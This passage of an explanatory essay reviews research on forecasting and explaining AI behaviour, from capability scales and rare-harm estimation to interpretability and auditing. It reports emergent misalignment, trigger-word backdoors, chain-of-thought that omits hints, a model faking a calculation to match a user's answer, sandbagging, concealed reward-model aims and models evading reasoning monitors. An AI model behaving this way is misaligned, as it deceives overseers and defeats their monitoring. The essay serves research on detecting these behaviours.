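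His own example is chess. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, didn't know what it would play on each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win. That prediction was still quite useful, and it becomes more reliable as a program improves. A beginner can be more certain of losing to Deep Blue than to a club player, though less able to guess its moves.

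Yampolskiy grants this, but points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and most of them are unsafe. In chess the path hardly matters, because the moves affect nothing outside the game. It matters a great deal when a manager tells an AI agent to halve a company's customer complaints. The manager may correctly predict that complaints will fall, but not that the agent will reduce them by hiding the complaint form.

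So a controller needs to predict something about the means as well as the result, but not every step. The manager only needs to know that the agent won't hide forms, lie to customers or delete records. Yampolskiy's best argument against this is an analogy from the podcast. If squirrels tried to list the ways of killing people, they would never think of the ones that people can. People's list of things a superintelligence mustn't do would probably have similar gaps.

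This seems a better argument than the proof, because it explains why the missed decisions might be the important ones. A company can partly address this problem by limiting what an agent can reach, as with the payment limit in front of the bank account. The limit also covers tricks nobody thought of, unless one of them gets around it.

### Which forecast a controller needs

The kind of prediction a controller needs depends on the decision it is about to make. A lender setting interest rates needs to know the overall repayment rate. To choose which applications its staff should read, it needs forecasts about individual cases. It rarely needs to know an exact output in advance, because someone can read the output before anyone acts on it. When an action can't be undone and no one will review it first, the lender needs to know how the system will behave in situations its tests didn't include,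 which is the hardest kind of forecast to test.

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that when a delivery robot loses a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, rather than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. They try to predict a system's "validity", which covers whether an output will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. They don't try to predict its exact behaviour, since people often want outputs they couldn't have produced themselves.

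They illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each achieve an average validity of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can check the map or look out of the window before deciding whether to get in. For two others, neither the road nor the fog reveals a simple pattern in the failures. The average doesn't distinguish between the six systems, but a passenger should clearly prefer one whose failures are easy to foresee.

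The researchers define a system's unpredictability as the best score, such as a Brier score, that any forecaster from a chosen group can achieve with a given amount of data and computing power. By this measure, a system is unpredictable only relative to the forecasters available so far, and a better forecaster may find a pattern. A system that always fails is also perfectly predictable, so predictability alone is not a reason to use a system.

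### Forecasts from past behaviour

The researchers report two early tests, in which they graded forecasts by Brier score (lower is better). In one, programs competed to find rewards in a simulated arena for testing animal-like skills. Forecasts based only on each program's past success rate scored 0.176. Adding the size, distance and position of the reward improved the score to 0.154. In the other, several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 reformatted messy data. The largest version was right about 69% of the time, so a forecaster who knew only that would have scored about 0.21. A small separate program that based its forecasts on features of each task scored 0.125.

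That program predicted whether GPT-3 would succeed at a task without using any information from inside GPT-3. When its users rejected every task to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

People did less well. Their ratings of how hard a question is predict where language models go wrong, but they didn't make good use of that difficulty when they had to spot the errors themselves.

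Many of the same researchers then built a general version. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other minds. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. An AI system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. Together, the abilities form a profile. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because the second demand exceeds its ability.

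The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to forecast from a question's ratings whether the model would succeed. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Anna, who says 0.9 every time, has an AUROC of 0.5, and Ben has an AUROC of 0.89.

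| Questions from | General scales | Language model trained on the question text | Simple word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the scales only matched a fine-tuned language model, though they took four seconds to train for each AI system instead of 300 hours. Their advantage was larger on new benchmarks, whole collections of tasks that the forecaster hadn't seen. The word statistics did slightly worse than chance on these. The scales also lost accuracy, especially for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, for which AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their data, including too few very hard questions. The forecasts were weakest on unfamiliar material, where predicting success is more useful.

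The weakest models in the study were among the hardest to forecast, whereas Yampolskiy expects systems to become more surprising as they become more intelligent. On familiar tasks, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for the much weaker Babbage-002. This isn't a direct test of his view, because no model in the study was a superintelligence and the forecasts covered whether a model's answer would be right, not what it would write.

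The work has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports in *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. Always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been right on 71% of the study's questions, so the method's accuracy is less impressive than the 88% figure suggests.

Knowing what a system is able to do doesn't settle what it will tend to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the method to tendencies such as risk aversion. More ability generally helps, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, an overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot. The best average is the $15 from the middle option. The researchers therefore model success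 as likely only when a tendency lies between a lower and an upper limit:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep it is. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with abilities predicted it better than using either alone. But the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards these tendencies and measured the tendencies with easy multiple-choice questions, and it is harder to find a tendency that nobody suspects.

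According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), a model's rating of its own skill at a task is a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it will do. Performance also varied widely between prediction tasks drawn from the same data, so a lender that found a model good at estimating applicants' incomes would still have to test how well it predicts defaults.

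### Forecasts of rare behaviour

Rare harm needs a different approach because a sample of ordinary size usually contains no examples of it. After 900 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.33% by the rule of three, which would mean 300 failures in 90,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring a probability instead of a pass or fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply once in a million attempts, and that probability is informative even if nobody ever sees the model comply.

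They then look at how the worst probability grows with the number of different requests. Imagine that the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Probability for the worst request |
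|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to study floods. The researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

They tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts that are too low are the worse mistake for safety, and 34% of theirs were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

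A developer could delay a release based on forecasts like these without knowing why the model sometimes complies. But most of the experiments used the probabilities that a model assigns to possible words, which many companies don't show to outsiders. The method also assumes that the requests in the test resemble those the model gets in use. That assumption fails if people keep changing their attack until one works, or if the model recognises the test.

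*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the same problem. For some requests, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. Repeating every request that often would take too much computation, so the researchers developed a more efficient way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each one. They used these estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they hadn't tested.

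### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

All these forecasts extend a pattern that people have already measured. In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported a behaviour that no such pattern had suggested. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with a program and receives code with a security hole that the answer never mentions. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

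In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned (roughly, they showed hostile or harmful aims), compared with none of the original model's. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on secure code, and another on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Both behaved normally. So the insecure code alone didn't cause the effect. It also mattered that the assistant was apparently deceiving someone who had asked for help.

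In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a trigger word. The model then gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who didn't know the word would have seen almost no misaligned answers, and would have confidently but wrongly predicted that the model would rarely give them.

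*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, notes that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes such misplaced confidence. Suppose someone had given each answer to the eight questions a 99% chance of being acceptable. With 20% of the answers misaligned, they would have scored about 0.196. Someone who knew only the overall rate, and so gave every answer an 80% chance, would have scored 0.16.

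Explanations followed within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the inside of a model before and after such training. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training seems to have taught the model to play a bad character, which then affected its behavior in general.

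If this explanation is right and insecure code makes models misaligned by suggesting a bad character, training on other harmful advice should do the same. Turner and colleagues confirmed this by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even to questions on other subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later found that being bad in general was easier for a model to learn than giving bad advice only about medicine. A model could learn to limit its bad advice to medicine, but only if the training specifically penalised the wider change.

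So understanding how the system worked inside helped people predict its behaviour in a new kind of situation, where records of past behaviour had been little help. But the researchers gained this understanding after the surprising behaviour had appeared, and they knew what to look for only because black-box testing had found it.

### Predictors that read activations

People can use what is inside a model before anyone can explain it. For each input, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a forecast. Researchers fit the probe's weights on past cases, much as the lender fitted its network.

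Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on general trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they predicted correctness better than methods that didn't use activations and better than the model's own stated confidence. They did poorly on questions that require mathematical reasoning.

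*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) had more success with mathematics and programming, using probes fitted on those subjects. The probes' forecasts were clearly better than those based on surface features, such as a question's length. The probes also detected a kind of difficulty that differed from what people find difficult, and the difference grew when the models reasoned for longer. People who forecast from their own sense of difficulty may therefore become less accurate as models reason more.

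Prediction doesn't always require looking so far inside the system. In the GPT-3 experiment, the probabilities that the largest model gave to its own words yielded a Brier score of 0.096, better than the 0.125 of the separate program, which used only the task as input. But users had to run GPT-3 to get these probabilities.

A probe needs white-box access but doesn't explain what it detects. It may show that a certain combination of activations usually comes before a wrong answer, but not why. Whether that's enough depends on how conditions change later. If the probe relies on a pattern that merely accompanied errors in its training cases, it can fail in new conditions, just as the pneumonia model would have. That may be why the trivia probes failed on mathematics.

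### Estimating without sampling

Training a probe requires examples of the model failing, and there may be none for a failure that happens once in a billion runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group in California, hopes to work out the probability of such rare failures from a network's structure.

A single unit shows why this could work. Suppose the unit computes max(0, x), and its input x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. What is its average output? With 10,000 random inputs, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.006, and each further correct digit takes a hundred times as many inputs. A line of calculus gives

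1/√(2π) ≈ 0.3989

with no inputs at all. The advantage is even greater for rare events. The formula for the bell curve says that x will exceed 6 about once in a billion draws, which someone drawing samples would need billions of draws to discover.

In a deep network, each unit's input depends on many others, so the exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Approximations can replace it, but their errors may build up from layer to layer. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman describes ARC's test of progress, which is whether an estimate based on the network's structure can be at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of computing.

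Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had already set up a trial of rare-event methods at ARC, using small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next one, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

Wu and Hilton compared two alternatives to plain sampling. One searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then adjusts the estimate to account for the search. The other records activations, splits each into a part that favours the token and a remainder, and pairs every such part with every remainder. This turns 1,000 recorded activations into a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the originals did. Both methods beat plain sampling in their trial, and searching the inputs did best.

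In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) returned to these small models. They point out that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that works and so returns an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoids this, but it wrongly treats the two parts as independent and tends to give estimates that are too high.

Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Getting a tenth of the way to the token might happen in one case in ten, and getting from there to the next stage in another one in ten. Nine such stages give

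(1/10)⁹ = one in a billion

At each stage, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly, keeping them close to activations the model normally produces.

Which method won depended on the scoring. The Brier score doesn't help here because a forecast of zero for an event with a probability of one in 100,000 adds only 0.0000000001 to the expected score. Parulekar and Liu designed a score based on relative error that can penalize low estimates more than high ones. When the penalties were about equal, their method beat the recombining one on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When low estimates were penalized heavily, recombining could win because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombining for that reason.

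Both methods use the model's internals to produce better samples, so neither is what ARC ultimately wants. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 ARC paper, comes closer. Its method estimates how activations are distributed in each layer of a simple kind of network, without running the network on any inputs. If the layers are wide enough, this takes less computing than sampling for the same accuracy, and it does particularly well on rare events. But these networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything.

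Training makes the problem much harder because it creates structure that the approximations don't account for. In January 2026, ARC published a collection of very small trained networks, each with fewer than 1,500 weights, as a challenge to other researchers. One of them has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC's researchers had not managed to explain it fully.

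## Testing whether an explanation is true

ARC's researchers want to account for everything a small network does, but most people who ask for an explanation want much less. A refused loan applicant, for example, wants to know the true reason for one refusal, and she can't tell from reading the lender's letter whether the stated reason is the true one.

As with the letter that wrongly blamed a low income, someone can test the reason by resubmitting her application with one fact changed. If a short time in her job caused the refusal, the same application with four years in the job should score better. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so for these models a tester compares rates over many runs:

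effect = rate with the supposed cause − rate without it

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent test explanations of models' behaviour thousands of times. The agent looks through a model's answers for odd behaviour, guesses at a cause, edits the prompt and measures what changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function that generates random numbers. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second number, so with 10 and 2 it produces anything from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The program called the two numbers "max" and "min", and the agent suspected that these names had caused the mistake, so it changed them to "a" and "b". Gemma then made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30, a drop of 83 percentage points.

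The explanation identifies what in the prompt caused the mistake, but not which computations inside Gemma turned the names into a wrong range, because nobody looked inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues find the agent's written explanations often compelling but think many are partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

### A refusal at minus thirty

Suppose a lender scores applicants in points. Everyone starts at +20, a hundred facts about the applicant add or subtract points, and the lender refuses anyone who ends below 0. For one applicant the hundred facts together subtract 50:

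20 − 50 = −30

Her letter gives two reasons, a short time in her job and a missed payment. A tester sets each to a neutral value in turn and finds that the first cost her 12 points and the second 8. Both reasons are real. But with both of them removed, the score is

−30 + 20 = −10

which is still a refusal. The letter's explanation is true but incomplete. If she stays in her job for four years, pays every bill on time and applies again, the lender may well refuse her again.

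The number of reasons the letter would have to name to reverse the decision depends on how the points are spread across the other 98 facts, so it could differ greatly between two applicants with the same score from the same network. Here those facts subtract 30 points, or about 0.3 each on average. If they are all about that size, it takes 33 more of them to get from −10 to 0, so the letter would list 35 reasons. If three of them subtract 4 points each, five reasons are enough.

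This example is easy because each fact changes the score by a fixed amount. In a neural network, the effect of one fact often depends on the others. For example, a rule might subtract 40 points from anyone with a low income, a short time in the job, or both. Suppose an applicant with both scores −20. Raising her income alone leaves her score at −20, and so does lengthening only her time in the job. A tester who changes one fact at a time will conclude that neither matters, although changing both raises the score to +20. A hundred facts make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so the tester needs some idea of which combinations to try.

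The tester also has to decide what "removing" a fact means. An application must state some income, so the tester has to replace a low income with another figure. The number of points lost to low income will depend on whether that figure is the average or only slightly above the applicant's own income.

### Accurate, short and complete

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses nearly the same example, a mortgage network that bases its decisions on a hundred facts. Yampolskiy argues that an explanation listing all hundred facts and the network's weights would be of little use to anyone, while one that names only the top one or two would be inaccurate, because the rest also contributed. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both "100% accurate and comprehensible". He also claims that some decisions are incomprehensible,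 meaning that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them.

The short explanation can be incomplete and still be accurate. "Your time in the job and your missed payment lowered your score by 20 points" is true and easy to follow. It becomes misleading if the letter implies that these were the whole reason, which the lender can prevent by adding that the two together did not decide the outcome.

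Yampolskiy also makes a mathematical argument that treats explanation as a kind of compression, since a useful explanation has to be simpler than the model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N zeros and ones but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This is correct, but it only proves that some strings can't be compressed. A trained network isn't a random string, and an explanation of one refusal doesn't need enough detail to rebuild the network. To report that the missed payment lowered the score by 8 points, the lender can leave out everything the network does with other people's applications.

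His claim is more plausible for the superintelligence he has in mind. Such a system might base a decision on thousands of small considerations, far more than the thirty-five reasons in the letter, and they might not group into anything people have a word for. He adds that a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but that it would sometimes have to pass over the best one. The researchers accepted that kind of loss when they rejected the most accurate pneumonia model because nobody could read it.

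Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what the person wants to do with it. If the applicant never missed a payment, the two-reason letter lets her point out the mistake, but it doesn't tell her how to get the loan. A regulator who suspects that the lender discriminates by nationality needs to test the effect of nationality and of facts that might stand in for it, such as the postcode, but can ignore most other factors. An engineer who wants to know how the network will behave in a recession needs much more information than either of them, and may not be able to get it.

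### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European courts have had to decide whether a company must give people a long explanation of an automated decision or a short one. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and another court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what it had to provide.

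The Court of Justice of the EU gave its judgment in Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

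That last suggestion is the test from the loan example. A lender could follow it by telling the applicant that she would have scored −10 without the two stated reasons. To get that score, its staff only need to run a changed application through the network.

Companies often answer such requests by claiming that the information is a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a company must then give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Someone outside the company can therefore check the explanation even when the customer doesn't see all of it.

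### Asking the model

A language model can write an explanation of its own decision, whereas a loan-scoring model outputs only a number and someone else has to write the letter explaining it. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, and it often reads like a frank account of how they reached the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such accounts leave things out. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning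 that mentioned it.

Young ran a similar experiment on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Among the 10,276 cases in which a text hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and depended heavily on the type of hint:

| How the hint presented the answer | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
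|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| The view of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Information from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% |

The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen's team had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his marking was more generous. Marking the same answers by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. No single figure can therefore establish how faithful these models are. But even by the first method, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't acknowledge the influence in a quarter of the influenced answers.

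People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning and 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. But they may have left it out because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons.

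A different objection is that these experiments treat an omission as a falsehood. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to think harder about option B, and the considerations it then writes down might really produce its answer. Like the two-reason letter, that reasoning would be true but incomplete. A reader would still not learn that a professor's supposed opinion had changed the answer, and couldn't predict what the model would do without it.

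Researchers can also alter the model's reasoning. If they insert a mistake halfway through and the answer doesn't change, the model wasn't relying on that step. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on earlier Claude models, and also tried cutting the reasoning short. According to Young, how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

In an experiment with two small models, Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. The researchers had first trained models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. Training improved these predictions, bringing the models' performance close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had read the same conversations. The researchers then trained the two small models on data about each other, and each predicted the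 other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

### Written reasoning as a warning sign

AI companies mostly use written reasoning for a more modest purpose. A second program, called a monitor, reads it and raises an alarm if it finds signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning can be incomplete, as long as it contains such signs when the model is doing something wrong. This property is called monitorability.

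In September 2026 OpenAI's model card for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease means that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's definition, which is quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI found the decrease in its standard tests, and also ran adversarial tests that gave the model an incentive to avoid detection.

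OpenAI's *Safety overview* concludes that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. The overview notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text, and found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

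That last finding is good news, but it isn't independent of the others. To the extent that OpenAI's evaluators used the written reasoning to recognise violations, a model whose reasoning reveals less would seem to commit fewer violations than it does.

Developers' design choices can also make this evidence disappear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces any text. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until people could read none of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

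*Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic, predicting that written reasoning will very likely become unable to serve its present purpose within a year.

### Features and circuits

Researchers who can't rely on what a model writes can try to read its computation. Reading it one neuron at a time is difficult because most neurons, the small formulas that make up a network, respond to many unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons, which is called superposition.

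Three concepts can share two neurons, for instance, if their patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose B is present with strength 2. The two neurons then have values of −1 and 1.73. The first neuron's −1 could have come from B or C, so that value alone doesn't show which concept is present. Multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in a concept's pattern and adding the products gives −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. If negative results are treated as absent concepts, only B remains, with strength 2. The method works less well when several concepts are present. With A and B both at strength 1, it gives 0.5 for each.

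In a real network nobody knows the patterns in advance, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns a large set of them from recorded activations. It is trained to reconstruct each activation from only a few patterns. These patterns are the features mentioned earlier, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

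A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them, so researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another from one layer to the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and recorded which ones contributed to a given output. When the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

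This diagram is itself an explanation, so it needs the same test as the loan letter. If the model really goes through Texas, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated the "California" ones, and it answered "Sacramento". (The diagram also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model had a shortcut as well.)

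Probes, including those that forecast a model's mistakes, need this test even more, because they show that information is present in the activations but the model may not be using it. A probe might find the applicant's age in a lender's network because age correlates with time in the job, even if age makes no difference to the score. A researcher can alter the part of the activations that carries age and see whether the score changes.

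### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same study compared a model's account of a calculation with what happened inside. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths running at once:

1. One path worked with rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other used only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table.
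3. The two then combined. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the paths they found contain no carrying. The researchers checked that the same features were active in this longer conversation as when the model was given only the sum.

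They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add as training gradually adjusted its weights, and nothing forced the two to agree. The result was right and the explanation described a valid method, but the model had used a different one. A user checking the sum by the stated method would have found nothing wrong.

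The last-digit feature also turned up in unexpected places, which let the researchers test the explanation again. In a list of references, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped it get 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

The researchers also caught the model writing false reasoning. A user asked it to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and claimed to have got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. Internally, it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. Whenever the researchers changed the user's answer, the written calculation changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, the model reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

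Anyone could have discovered that the calculation wasn't genuine without looking inside the system, because changing the user's answer only changes the input. Looking inside also showed how the system did it, by using division to work backwards from the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The stand-in doesn't fully match the original model, and nobody can interpret the difference. The method also can't show why the model paid attention to the user's answer. Some of the checks are weaker than they appear, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees that the diagram will be right about direct effects in certain layers. They therefore put most weight on whether an intervention changes the model's actual output as predicted.

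### Hunting for a planted flaw

These studies mostly started with a behaviour and looked for its cause. An auditor has a harder job, because they have not been told what is wrong, or whether anything is wrong at all. Researchers practise this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. For example, it would add a verse about itself to a poem because its training documents said that the reward model gave such verses higher scores. Further training taught it to keep this aim secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden aim. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could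 only ask the model questions. The result can't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams had the data too.

When Lindsey and colleagues later examined this model, they found a feature for the reward model's biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of an added verse from about 48% to 12%. This is strong evidence that the features helped cause the behaviour, but the researchers knew what they were looking for.

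Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Trenton Bricken, Rowan Wang and colleagues, therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent with interpretability tools, and the agent also found the hidden aim.

Other flaws have been harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues describe a game in which auditors try to identify models that deliberately perform below their ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. Taylor's team warns that one group of auditors and ten models can't yield a reliable detection rate. They also don't treat a method's success as strong evidence if it came after the auditors had learned which models were underperforming.

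AuditBench measures how often an AI agent can identify behaviour planted in a model. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. The models were further trained not to disclose this behaviour. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, which is a generous standard.

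| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| The same, with the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| The same, with the first words of the model's answer supplied | 51.6% |
| A tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Tools that use a model's internals helped on the models easiest to audit, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent. The "honesty" tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

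In one group of tests, tools helped the agent discover that some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. Through conversation alone, it discovered this in only one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with features from a sparse autoencoder, in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

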